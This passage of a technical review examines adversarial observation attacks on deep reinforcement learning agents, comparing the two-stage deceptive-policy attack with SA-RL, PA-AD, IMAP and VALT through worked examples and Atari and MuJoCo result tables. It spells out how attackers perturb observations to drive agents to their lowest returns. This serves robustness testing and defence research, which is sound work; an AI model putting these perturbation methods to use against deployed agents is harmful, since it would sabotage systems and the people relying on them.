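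| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.06 | −6.9 |

The two-stage attack chooses A because its KL divergence is lower, although B does far more harm. Since π⁻ takes the first two actions equally often, the divergence does not distinguish between them as substitutes for the third. But the second action's reward is nearly as low as the third's, while the first action's is the highest. Swapping the first two probabilities in A leaves the divergence at 0.90 but lowers the expected reward from 0.2 to −7.

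Changing the measure of distance doesn't help. Total variation distance is 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B. The KL divergence in the opposite order, D_KL(π⁻‖π_h), is 0.58 for A and 0.70 for B. The attacker also chooses A if it adds the entropy term or maximises the probability of the worst action. None of these measures depends on the rewards of the actions that π⁻ avoids.

The bound holds for A, but it is far too high to be useful. The expected reward of π⁻ is −8.9, so the first action has an advantage of 18.9. The victim takes this action ten times as often as π⁻ does, so β₁ is 9. With only one decision, γ is effectively zero and the second penalty disappears. The bound on the victim's reward is then −8.9 + 18.9 × 9, or about 161, although the highest reward in the environment is 10.

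Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove a related result in Case II of their Lemma 26. The attacker knows the worst policy and tries to make the victim take that policy's action as often as possible. The environment has one decision and three actions with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, so the worst policy always takes the third. The budget lets the attacker shift at most ε of probability to the third action from either of the other two, and both choices meet its objective equally well. But taking the probability from the best action lowers the expected reward by ε(r₁ − r₂) more than taking it from the second, so an attacker that takes it from the second meets its objective without finding the strongest attack.

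Suppose the victim normally takes the three actions from the example above with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker can shift a probability of 0.2. The expected reward is −7 if the attacker takes this probability from the first action and −3.4 if from the second. The difference is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, as in the lemma.

The lemma is weaker than the result for attacks on the preferred action, because those attacks can miss the strongest attack entirely, whereas here the strongest attack is among the solutions and the attacker may find it by luck. Matching all of π⁻'s probabilities breaks the tie, but not according to harm. With π⁻ = (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), the KL divergence is 0.90 if the attacker takes the probability from the first action and 0.75 if it takes it from the second. The second option has the lower divergence because it leaves the first two actions equally likely, at 0.3 each.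 The two-stage attacker would therefore choose the less harmful option.

The attacker could avoid these mistakes by minimising Σₐ π_h(a|s) Q^(π⁻)(s, a), the objective that the imitation replaced. It would then choose B in the first example and take probability from the best action in the second. With a single decision, the victim's own Q-values would work just as well, because there are no later actions to make assumptions about. But Q-values based on π⁻ wouldn't help in the two-room example at the small budget, because they still give Left a value of −100. The attacker would still let the victim go Left and collect +10.

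### Small errors over many steps

The deceptive policy can also be out of reach even when the attacker can nearly always make the victim take the intended action. Suppose π⁻ makes a robot walk along a narrow beam to a switch that gives a reward of −100. Under attack, the victim follows π⁻ with probability 0.95 at each step, and any wrong step makes it fall onto a soft floor, where it gets no reward. On a beam of 20 steps, the victim reaches the switch 36% of the time, for an expected return of about −36. On a beam of 50 steps, it gets there less than 8% of the time, for an expected return of about −8.

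The average distance that the two-stage attack minimises is 0.05 in both cases because it covers only states that π⁻ visits, and π⁻ never leaves the beam. The exact formula also includes the floor, weighted by how often the attacked victim ends up there. If the floor had a pit with a 20-point penalty, sending the robot straight to the pit would do more harm than aiming for the switch on any beam longer than 31 steps. But training gives π⁻ no incentive to learn where the pit is.

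Researchers who train robots to copy human demonstrations call this problem compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how small errors take the robot into states that are rare in the demonstrations, where it makes further errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some simple-looking tasks with continuous actions, such as forces on a joint, the loss in performance from imperfect imitation can exceed the error measured on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. As a rough illustration, a deviation that doubles at every step grows from 0.001 to about 1 after ten steps.

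The bound of Achiam and colleagues grows only with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is compatible with the exponential result because the two measure errors differently. The bound uses total variation distance, which is 1 between two deterministic policies even if their forces differ by only a thousandth. The exponential result uses the size of the difference in force. For a walking robot, an imitation that closely matches the forces can therefore still lead to very different movements later on.

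The comparison with imitation learning is limited because the attacker can query π⁻ for an action in any state and compute a new perturbation for it, while a robot that learns from demonstrations may have no example of what the expert would do in an unfamiliar state. However, π⁻ may choose a poor action in a state where it has had little or no training, and the perturbation may not make the victim take the chosen action.

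Data aggregation, or DAgger, is a standard remedy for compounding error. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* explains, it involves running the trained policy, asking the expert for the correct action in the states the policy actually visits, and training the policy again with these examples. An attacker can't retrain the victim, but it could similarly run the attack, collect the states the victim reaches, and train π⁻ further from those states with reversed rewards. In the beam example, π⁻ would then learn to find the pit after a fall. It still wouldn't learn that the victim is likely to fall, so it would keep choosing the beam.

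Drift doesn't always weaken an attack. In many tasks most behaviour scores badly, so a failed attempt to follow π⁻ is still harmful. A hopping robot pushed towards a particular way of falling will probably fall, even if in a different way. Errors matter more when the lowest return requires a long, precise sequence of actions, as when a robot has to walk backwards without falling over. They matter little in Pong because each new ball gives the attacker another chance.

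### When each assumption is the better guess

The pessimistic assumption is the better guess if the attacker will have little influence on the victim after the current step, for example because the budget is small or because the victim behaves robustly in the states where the most harm is possible. The assumption is also adequate as long as the attack leaves the order of the options unchanged. Sun, Zheng and colleagues remark that a trained agent's policy is usually far from the worst one, so a small budget will often be too small to make the victim follow the worst policy.

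The optimistic assumption is the better guess if the attacker can control the victim long enough to carry out most of a harmful plan. Its advantage is largest when the plan starts with actions that normally lead to good results, like going Left in the two-room example.

A developer can partly check which situation applies by running π⁻ on its own and comparing its return with the attacked victim's. If the victim does much better than π⁻, it makes sense to also run an attack of the other kind and keep the lower return.

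In the two-room example, this would give the right answer at both budgets. But it fails if one adds a middle room, where the victim normally plays Safe for +9 and the attacker can make it fall for −50, while Jump in the left room remains out of reach:

| First move | Victim's own Q-value | Q-value under π⁻ | Lowest return the attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −100 | +10 |
| Middle | 9 | −50 | −50 |
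| Right | 8 | −5 | −5 |

An attacker that relies on the victim's Q-values chooses Right and gets −5, while the two-stage attacker chooses Left and gets +10. The true worst case is −50. To find it, an attacker has to learn what it can make this particular victim do within the budget.

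## What the 2021 experiments measured

In 2021, Qiaoben and colleagues tested how closely an attacker can make a trained agent copy a deceptive policy, which theory alone can't determine. They ran the tests on walking robots and Atari games. Their attack usually left the agent with a lower score than the attacks they compared it with did, and in several games the score fell to the lowest possible value or close to it.

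### Agents, rival attacks and deceptive policies

Qiaoben and colleagues attacked PPO agents controlling four robots, Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had released the agents in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. That paper also introduced an attack that trains a network to choose the perturbations. It calls the attack "optimal", in quotation marks, because a trained network only approximates the strongest attacker. Qiaoben and colleagues ran every attack for 50 episodes and set perturbation budgets in the ℓ∞ norm.

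The Atari games were Pong, Qbert, SpaceInvaders and BeamRider, each with a DQN, an A2C and a PPO victim. Each score in the Atari tables is an average over only five episodes, and the budgets are in the ℓ2 norm. There were also fewer rival attacks, partly because Robust Sarsa needs continuous actions. The PPO agents faced only random noise, MAD and the two-stage attack. Qiaoben and colleagues left out the learned attack, arguing that it may not be practical for observations as large as Atari images.

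Qiaoben and colleagues used the median of their five deceptive policies for the two-stage attack, but reported the lowest score from several settings for Robust Sarsa and the learned attack. This favours the other two attacks, which makes the two-stage attack's wins more convincing. A developer looking for the worst case would try all five deceptive policies and keep the lowest score.

In MuJoCo, each deceptive policy started as a copy of the victim's network. The paper's main text gives 1 million training steps for the deceptive policy, but the appendix gives 1,000. Starting from the victim's network may make the deceptive policy easier to imitate, since both networks initially process observations the same way. It also means the MuJoCo results don't show whether one deceptive policy would work against many victims.

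### Walking robots

| | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 5,861 | 3,290 | 4,491 | 7,102 |
| Random noise | 5,528 | 2,850 | 4,275 | 5,336 |
| Critic attack | 5,071 | 2,090 | 4,131 | 5,584 |
| MAD | 1,648 | 1,869 | 902 | 1,799 |
| Robust Sarsa | 413 | 2,808 | 1,299 | 339 |
| Learned attack | −493 | 637 | 880 | −658 |
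| Two-stage attack | −841 | 112 | −30 | −315 |

The two-stage attack gave the lowest score on three robots, and the learned attack gave the lowest on HalfCheetah. Qiaoben and colleagues report that their attack made Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d move backwards. They also tested the black-box snooping attack, under which scores ranged from 1,266 to 3,978 points.

Robust Sarsa is the fairest test of the two assumptions on these robots, because the critic attack has no proper Q-values to use against a PPO agent. Robust Sarsa relies on the victim's own values, and victims scored about 650 to 2,700 points higher against it than against the two-stage attack.

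Some of the rival attacks may have been weaker than they should have been, however. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper reports results for the same released agents, and some of them differ considerably:

| | Hopper, Qiaoben and colleagues (ε = 0.07) | Hopper, Zhang and colleagues (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d, Qiaoben and colleagues (ε = 0.15) | Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
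| No attack | 3,290 | 3,167 | 4,491 | 4,472 |
| Random noise | 2,850 | 2,101 | 4,275 | 3,007 |
| Critic attack | 2,090 | 1,464 | 4,131 | 3,424 |
| MAD | 1,869 | 1,410 | 902 | 2,869 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2,808 | 794 | 1,299 | 1,336 |
| Learned attack | 637 | 636 | 880 | 1,086 |

On Hopper, agents attacked with Robust Sarsa scored 2,808 points in one paper and 794 in the other. The attack budgets are nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from how well each team tuned the attack. The two-stage attack still lowers the score further, to 112, but its lead over Robust Sarsa is about 680 points when measured against the 794 result, down from about 2,700 against the 2,808 result.

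The Walker2d figures are harder to reconcile. Qiaoben and colleagues list a budget three times as large, yet random noise did much less damage in their test. They may have generated the noise differently, or one of the papers may give the wrong budget. The two-stage attack's −30 is therefore comparable only with the other scores in the same paper.

On Ant, the learned attack scored −493 in Qiaoben and colleagues' test but −872 in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two-stage attack scored −841, so it may have beaten the learned attack on Ant only because Qiaoben and colleagues' run of the learned attack was weaker. The two-stage attack's win on Hopper is more reliable, because both papers report almost the same score for the learned attack there.

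Sun, Zheng and colleagues later lowered the Ant agent's score to −2,580 using another learned attack with the same budget of 0.15, so −841 was not the true worst case. The victim appears to be the same, since they list the same scores for it as Zhang and colleagues do, both without an attack and under earlier attacks. On Hopper, the attack by Sun, Zheng and colleagues left the agent with 160 points at a budget of 0.075, about the same as the 112 points left by the two-stage attack at a budget of 0.07.

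The MuJoCo results also don't show that the attacked robots behaved like the worst policy. If HalfCheetah ran backwards as fast as it normally runs forwards, it would presumably score several thousand points below zero, far lower than −315. Either the deceptive policy was far from the worst, or the victim copied it poorly. The results tables don't include the deceptive policies' scores, which would help distinguish these explanations.

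### Atari games

For the DQN and A2C victims, one can compare the critic attack and the two-stage attack with the same method of computing perturbations. The table gives the scores for single-step FGSM and for ten steps of PGD:

| Victim and game | Budget | No attack | Critic, FGSM | Two-stage, FGSM | Critic, PGD | Two-stage, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Qbert | 0.007 | 9,402 | 192.5 | 193.8 | 157.5 | 13.8 |
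| DQN, Pong | 0.004 | 20.5 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 |
| DQN, SpaceInvaders | 0.012 | 509 | 101.0 | 47.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN, BeamRider | 0.014 | 2,252 | 134.2 | 308.0 | 149.6 | 6.6 |
| A2C, Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 168.0 | 47.0 | 437.0 | 301.0 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.008 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| A2C, SpaceInvaders | 0.014 | 634 | 150.0 | 80.4 | 148.4 | 26.6 |
| A2C, BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 207.7 | 455.4 | 248.2 | 188.3 |

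With PGD, the two-stage attack gave the lower score in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. With FGSM, its score was lower in four, equal or almost equal in two, and clearly higher for both victims in BeamRider.

The BeamRider result is surprising because Qiaoben and colleagues chose BeamRider and SpaceInvaders as examples of games where untargeted attacks should fail. In both games, as at the gateway in their grid world, the agent has to go near danger to score. Yet with FGSM in BeamRider, the DQN agent scored 189 points under Huang and colleagues' untargeted attack and 308 under the two-stage attack, and the A2C agent scored 280 and 455.

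The likely reason is that one gradient step gives the attacker too little control to cause a particular action, as Hussenot and colleagues had already found. An untargeted attack doesn't need that much control, and an attack based on Q-values can cause a different harmful action instead.

The DQN results fit this explanation. Going from one step to ten lowered the agent's score under the two-stage attack from 194 to 14 in Qbert, from 47 to 0 in SpaceInvaders and from 308 to 7 in BeamRider. The extra steps hardly helped the critic attack in the same games, and in BeamRider the agent's score rose slightly. The critic attack's perturbations were probably already good enough to cause the actions it targeted, but those actions weren't the most harmful in the long run.

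More steps didn't always make an attack stronger. In Qbert, the A2C agent scored higher under PGD than under FGSM for every attack: 301 instead of 47 for the two-stage attack, 437 instead of 168 for the critic attack, and roughly double for both untargeted attacks. PGD's ten steps may have been too small to use the whole budget, or optimizing the attack on each image may have done less harm over the whole game. The A2C agent's true worst case in Qbert is at most 47, apart from sampling error, but a developer who ran only PGD, supposedly the stronger method, would have reported 301.

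The PPO victims don't provide a test of the pessimistic assumption, because MAD uses no Q-values:

| PPO victim | Budget | No attack | MAD, FGSM | Two-stage, FGSM | MAD, PGD | Two-stage, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.002 | 16,999 | 331.0 | 127.0 | 340.0 | 271.0 |
| Pong | 0.001 | 20.6 | −18.5 | −21.0 | −19.0 | −21.0 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.014 | 952 | 209.4 | 173.0 | 172.4 | 166.0 |
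| BeamRider | 0.008 | 1,873 | 526.0 | 364.5 | 508.0 | 371.4 |

The two-stage attack has the lowest score, or ties for it, with all twelve victims when the better of FGSM and PGD is used for each attack. Qiaoben and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms every other attack in every game. The ties in Pong contradict this claim, and some of the other differences are too small to support it.

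### How close the scores came to the minimum

Qiaoben and colleagues describe their attack as the first to achieve "the nearly lowest reward in several Atari environments". The lowest possible score is −21 in Pong and 0 in Qbert, SpaceInvaders and BeamRider. The two-stage attack with PGD reduced the DQN agents' scores to 13.8 in Qbert, −21 in Pong, 0 in SpaceInvaders and 6.6 in BeamRider, which supports the description. The Pong result is weak evidence that the attack was the first, because older attacks also reached −21 in the same tests.

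In SpaceInvaders, the DQN agent scored 0 in all five episodes, so 0 is its true worst case at that budget. In Qbert, a stronger attack could lower the average by at most another 13.8 points. Neither conclusion depends on whether the optimistic assumption is correct or whether the theory behind the attack applies.

The score of 0 in SpaceInvaders also suggests that the attack did more than confuse the agent. An agent that moves and fires at random would probably hit something in five games. Random perturbations left the DQN agent with 217 points, and MAD with PGD left it with 190. A score of 0 required the attacker to prevent every hit, which is easier to explain if the agent was following a plan for avoiding points.

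Whether the A2C agents' scores are "nearly lowest" depends on the scale. BeamRider's 188 points are only about 1% of the unattacked score but well above zero, and SpaceInvaders' 26.6 points are about 4%. The PPO agents kept much more in two games, scoring 166 points in SpaceInvaders (about 17% of the normal score) and 365 in BeamRider (about 19%). The paper's appendix accordingly claims nearly the lowest reward only for DQN and A2C, and calls the results for PPO "competitive".

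The PPO agents may have kept some points because they are harder to manipulate, because the deceptive policies were poor, or because PGD failed to find perturbations that would have worked. In SpaceInvaders, MAD and the two-stage attack left almost the same score, 172 and 166. This similarity is only weak evidence that the victim can't do much worse, because both attacks compute gradients through the same network and could fail for the same reason.

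### Budgets and sampling error

The budgets differ between agents as well as between games. In Qbert, the budget was 0.007 against the DQN agent and 0.002 against the PPO agent, so the PPO agent's higher score of 271 under PGD doesn't show that PPO makes agents more robust. In SpaceInvaders, a smaller budget can't explain the PPO agent's higher score, because it scored 166 at a budget of 0.014 while the DQN agent scored 0 at 0.012.

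A large budget can also hide differences between attacks. In Pong, nearly every attack on the A2C agent reached −21, so it is almost impossible to tell from that game which attack is strongest. In SpaceInvaders and BeamRider, random noise alone reduced the DQN agent's score by more than half. An agent that already fails under random noise is a poor test of how well an attacker plans, although attacks that reach zero in these games still do much more damage than noise.

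Qiaoben and colleagues also plot scores at several budgets, with 50 episodes for each attack, which reduces the risk that their results depend on a lucky choice of budget. They report that their attack produced the lowest score in each Atari setting. This makes the overall ranking more credible than the five-episode tables alone do, but another attack could still be better at some of the smaller budgets, where imitation is hardest.

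The averages in the tables come from five episodes each, so they are considerably uncertain. Their standard errors are a little under half the standard deviation between episodes. In BeamRider, the A2C agent averaged 188 under the two-stage attack with PGD (standard deviation 127) and 248 under the critic attack (standard deviation 48). The difference of 60 points is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily account for it. The PPO agent's 166 and 172 in SpaceInvaders are also indistinguishable. By contrast, the DQN agent's fall from 150 to 6.6 in BeamRider is about four times its standard error.

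The MuJoCo averages are more reliable because each covers 50 episodes. On HalfCheetah, the learned attack's lead of 343 points over the two-stage attack is about eight times its standard error. But that standard error reflects only variation between episodes. Training a new attacker or a new deceptive policy could change the average itself, as the learned attack's two different scores on Ant suggest.

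### What caused the improvement

None of the comparisons changes only whether the attack is optimistic or pessimistic. Unlike MAD, the two-stage attack has a target, so its lower scores might come from targeting rather than from optimism. Like the two-stage attack, the critic attack aims for harmful actions, but it uses Q-values instead of matching action probabilities and doesn't train a new policy in the environment. Any of these differences could have contributed to the results.

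A cleaner experiment would use one attack, minimising the expected Q-value of the victim's action, and take the Q-values from the victim in one version and from the deceptive policy in the other. If network size, training time, budget and number of PGD steps were the same in both, any difference in scores would come from the choice between the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. A third version could match the deceptive policy's probabilities instead, to show whether imitation works better or worse than using Q-values.

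The MuJoCo victims were ordinary, undefended PPO agents, although Zhang and colleagues' paper also includes agents trained to resist attacks. Undefended agents are usually easier to control, which favours an attacker that expects to succeed almost fully. The tests therefore support the optimistic assumption mainly for agents that an attacker can already manipulate well.

### Use in later research

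Later papers have discussed the two-stage attack, but it hasn't become a standard baseline. Sun, Zheng and colleagues published their learned attack in the same year and compared it with MAD, Robust Sarsa and the earlier learned attack, among others, but not with the two-stage attack. So no paper seems to have run both their attack and the two-stage attack on the same Atari agents at the same budgets.

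*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tests a defence against four kinds of attack, which also don't include the deceptive-policy attack. The closest is the "enchanting" attack, in which a planner chooses harmful actions and the attacker alters the observations to make the victim take them. The planner has much the same role as the deceptive policy, but it doesn't have to be a policy trained with reversed rewards.

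In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues describe the pessimistic and optimistic assumptions and the two-stage method, but they do not rerun the method. They also describe a newer imitation attack by Yamabe and colleagues, which makes a victim follow a target behaviour without access to the victim's policy. The attack outperformed the black-box methods it was compared with on most robotic manipulation and driving tasks. That result concerns control over the victim's behaviour, which an attacker can achieve without finding the victim's lowest possible return.

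An independent test of the 2021 results should be feasible, because the GitHub user yingchengyang has published the official code in *Two-Stage-Attack*. It would be most informative to rerun the attack on Hopper and Ant, where several papers use the same released victims, and to report the deceptive policies' own scores alongside those of the attacked agents.

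## Attacks that learn the worst reachable behaviour

An attacker can run its attack and learn from the rewards the victim then collects, instead of using Q-values from the unattacked victim or from the worst policy. These rewards include the attack's effect on later steps and reflect what the attacker can make this particular victim do.

### Training an attacker against the victim

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had proved that finding the strongest attack on a fixed victim is an ordinary decision problem. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to solve it approximately. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. At each step:

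1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ, with one number for each number in the observation.
2. The attacker adds Δ to s and brings the result back within the budget.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation and collects a reward r.
4. The attacker records a reward of −r for itself.

After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network to earn more reward, while the victim's weights stay fixed. SA-RL treats the victim as part of the environment, so it needs no gradients from the victim, but it does need the victim's rewards. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, object that an outsider would have trouble getting the rewards used in training, though a developer testing their own agent has them.

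Zhang and colleagues first illustrated the idea in a small grid world without neural networks. The agent earned 1 for reaching a target and lost 1 whenever it entered a trap, and without an attack it always reached the target. The attacker could make the agent believe it was one square away from its true position. The strongest attacker led the agent into a trap repeatedly, so its undiscounted total reward fell without limit. A more accurate network would not have helped, because the weakness was in the policy.

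An attacker that solves its decision problem exactly also finds the true worst case in the two-room example. It tries every permitted observation in each room and records what the victim earns:

| Victim's first move | Lowest return found, small budget | Lowest return found, large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Left | +10 | −100 |
| Right | −5 | −5 |
| Attacker's choice | Right, for −5 | Left, for −100 |

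If the victim only sometimes jumps in the left room, the attacker learns how often and sends it Left only when that does more harm than going Right. The same method solves the version with a middle room, where the attacks with borrowed values got −5 and +10. The learned attacker tries the middle room, sees the victim fall, and gets −50.

### Why images are hard for SA-RL

Against the Atari agents, SA-RL's network has to output 28,224 numbers at every step. At the start of training these are close to random noise, which most agents tolerate well. FGSM's changes are effective because they all push the output in the same direction, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. In a linear function with n inputs, random changes typically shift the output √n times less than FGSM's do, or 168 times less with 28,224 inputs. The victim therefore behaves almost normally whatever the attacker tries, so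 the attacker learns little about which changes would help.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained SA-RL against DQN agents in seven Atari games, for 5 million frames each. Their RoadRunner agent scored 46,278 points without an attack, 44,725 under random noise and 43,615 under SA-RL. In Alien, the agent scored slightly more under SA-RL (1,693) than without it (1,623).

### A director and an actor

Sun, Zheng and colleagues designed their own attack, PA-AD, to make this search smaller. A trained network, the director, decides how the victim's behaviour should change. A gradient method, the actor, then looks for an observation that causes the change. It has nothing to do with the actor in actor-critic algorithms. Against a victim that always takes its highest-ranked action, each step works as follows:

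1. The director receives the true state s and names an action â.
2. The actor looks for the permitted observation s̃ that maximises π(â|s̃) − max over a ≠ â of π(a|s̃). If this gap is positive, the victim takes â.
3. The victim acts on s̃ and collects a reward r.
4. The director records a reward of −r, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it.

In Atari, the director picks one of at most 18 actions. For the Ant robot, it outputs eight joint forces, whereas SA-RL would output 111 numbers. The actor then brings the victim's forces as close to those eight values as it can.

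If the victim acts partly at random, the director outputs a direction d, with one number for each action. The numbers add up to zero because any probability one action gains must come from the others. For a robot vacuum cleaner that can go to the kitchen or the stairs, d = (−1, 1) means moving probability from the kitchen to the stairs. The actor then picks the observation that causes the largest change, among the permitted observations that change the victim's probabilities in exactly this direction.

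The director doesn't choose how far to push. Sun, Zheng and colleagues define the outermost boundary as the set of reachable policies that the attacker couldn't push any further from the victim policy in the same direction, in any state. By their Theorem 4, this boundary always contains a policy with the lowest reachable return, so the director only needs to consider policies on it.

For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner goes to the kitchen with probability 0.7, and the attacker can change this to anything from 0.4 to 0.8. If the robot's behaviour in every other state stays the same, its return either rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant as this probability increases. The lowest return therefore occurs at 0.4 or 0.8. The proof applies this fact to one state at a time. If a strongest attack stops short of the limit in some state, its change there has lowered the return or left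 it unchanged, so extending that change to the limit cannot raise the return.

The director has to learn from the rewards which of the two ends is worse, because that depends on what happens afterwards. MAD also pushes as far as it can, but always in the direction that changes the behaviour most, which here is towards 0.4.

Sometimes the strongest option is to leave the victim's behaviour unchanged, as at the start of the two-room example with the large budget. The theorem's formula for the boundary accidentally excludes policies that do this in some state, although the paper's description in words includes them. The attack can still handle this case, because if the director chooses a direction in which the attack cannot shift the victim's behaviour, only observations that leave that behaviour unchanged satisfy the actor's condition.

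### The director compared with a deceptive policy

Like a deceptive policy, the director chooses a target for the victim to follow. A deceptive policy controls the actions directly during training, so it learns what would happen if the victim always followed the target. But the director trains with the victim and the actor in place, so it learns what actually happens after it chooses a target, including when the victim does something else.

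In the two-room example with the small budget, the director targets Jump in the left room, but the victim still earns 10, so the director learns to send it Right instead. On the 50-step beam with a pit below, the victim would fall off in most episodes, so the director could learn to aim for the pit.

A director, unlike a deceptive policy, suits only one victim and one budget, and training it takes about as long as training the agent. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained their directors for 5 million frames against DQN agents trained for 6 million, and for 10 million frames against A2C agents trained for 10 million.

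### Scores from 2021

Sun, Zheng and colleagues ran each attack on their Atari agents for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the DQN agents' average scores, with the lowest score from any attack that involves no training of an attacker in the third column:

| Game | No attack | Best untrained attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
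| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

The agent scores lowest under PA-AD in every game, though in Seaquest the difference from the next strongest attack is within sampling error. In Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham the score is the lowest possible, so PA-AD reaches the agent's true worst case at that budget. SA-RL could in theory find the same attacks, but it lowers the score less than simple untrained attacks do in all seven games.

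On the walking robots, where observations are much smaller, SA-RL is a serious rival. The table includes agents defended with SA-PPO, a version of PPO that penalises the agent during training if its behaviour changes within the budget:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary agent, SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Ordinary agent, PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |
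| Defended agent, no attack | 3,705 | 4,487 | 3,632 | 4,292 |
| Defended agent, SA-RL | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Defended agent, PA-AD | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |

The defended Ant agent is the clearest example of how testing with a weaker attack can overstate robustness. A developer who tested it only with SA-RL, the strongest attack published before PA-AD, would have concluded that it keeps more than half of its normal score under attack. With the same budget, PA-AD reduced its score to far below zero.

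An agent can also become robust to one learned attack but remain vulnerable to another. Sun, Zheng and colleagues alternately trained a Hopper agent and a PA-AD attacker against each other. The agent then scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL.

The two-stage attack has results for these victims and budgets on only two robots. On Ant, PA-AD did far more damage. On HalfCheetah, the two-stage attack left the victim with a score of −315 and PA-AD left it with −356, a gap too small to show which attack is stronger. Nobody seems to have compared the two attacks directly.

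### An optimal formulation and the optimum

Sun, Zheng and colleagues define an attack as having an *optimal formulation* if every perfect solution to its objective is a strongest attack, for any environment, victim and budget. SA-RL has this property, and they prove in Theorem 7 that PA-AD does too. The two-stage attack lacks it, because in the two-room example with the small budget, the closest possible imitation of the deceptive policy earns the victim +10.

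The definition concerns perfect solutions, which training rarely finds. If SA-RL and PA-AD had both found the strongest attack on the four ordinary robots, their scores would match apart from sampling error. They clearly differ on Ant, where SA-RL stopped at least 1,708 points above the worst case, and on HalfCheetah, where PA-AD stopped at least 304 points above it. In Qiaoben and colleagues' tests, the two-stage attack reduced scores further than SA-RL on three of four robots, even though its formulation is not optimal.

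Zhang and colleagues also found such cases in 2021, when they attacked 28 agents, some ordinary and some trained to be robust. Robust Sarsa lowered the score more than SA-RL did for five of the agents, four of which had networks with a memory of earlier observations. The proof that the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem assumes a victim that responds only to its current observation, so a victim with memory makes the attacker's problem harder. Robust Sarsa also often beat trained attackers in Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou's 2026 comparison.

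One reason attackers miss the optimum is that they explore too little. In the version of the two-room example with a balcony, an attacker may find early on that the victim gets −5 for going Right and tripping. To discover the −100, it has to send the victim Left, onto the balcony and over the edge in the same episode, and the first two moves alone don't benefit the attacker.

Zheng and colleagues argue that SA-RL suffers from this because it explores only by adding random noise to its output. Their attack, IMAP, also trains a network to alter the observations, but adds a bonus for exploring. It maximises

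−(the victim's return) + τ × (exploration bonus),

where τ sets the weight of the bonus. They tried four bonuses. One rewards the attacker for leading the victim into many different states, one for moving away from regions it has already explored, one for luring the victim towards particular states, and one for behaving differently from its own earlier versions. A bonus can distract the attacker from doing harm, so they adjust τ during training.

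IMAP lowered the performance of agents trained with WocaR-PPO, a strong defence, by 34–54% on four walking tasks. One of these agents had learned to walk with its body close to the ground. SA-RL could neither trip it nor slow it down, but IMAP made it lean forward until it fell. No single bonus worked best in every case, and agents that resisted IMAP with one bonus sometimes failed against another.

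PA-AD's actor is another source of error. Sun, Zheng and colleagues use FGSM, a single gradient step, so the director can only learn the worst behaviour that FGSM is able to cause. Against victims that act partly at random, they also replace the exact condition on the direction with a score:

size of the change + λ × (cosine similarity between the change and d).

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the vacuum cleaner goes to the kitchen with probability 0.9, and the attacker can lower this to 0.1 but can't raise it. If the director picks the direction that raises this probability, the exact actor changes nothing. With λ = 1, lowering the probability to 0.1 scores 1.13 − 1 = 0.13, while doing nothing scores 0, so the approximate actor moves the policy in the opposite direction. Sun, Zheng and colleagues found little difference between values of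 λ from 0.2 to 5, and they consider poor exploration the larger problem.

### An attacker with a formula

Learned attackers are expensive to use in training a robust agent, because the agent keeps changing and the attacker has to keep up. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, replace the learned attacker with one that has a formula. Their method, VALT, assumes an attacker that shows observation s̃ in state s with probability

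ν(s̃|s) = p(s̃|s) exp(−V(s, s̃)/α) / Z.

Here V(s, s̃) is the victim's expected return if it acts on s̃ while the true state is s, plus a small bonus for acting randomly. The distribution p is uniform over the permitted observations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nakanishi and colleagues derive the formula by having the attacker minimise the victim's return plus α times the KL divergence between ν and p. The attacker is called "soft" because it favours harmful observations but doesn't always choose the worst one.

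Suppose three observations are possible in the vacuum cleaner's hallway, and they lead to returns of 10, 0 and −18:

| α | Observation worth 10 | Observation worth 0 | Observation worth −18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a large α, the attack is close to random noise. As α approaches zero, it becomes the strongest attack if the values V are correct.

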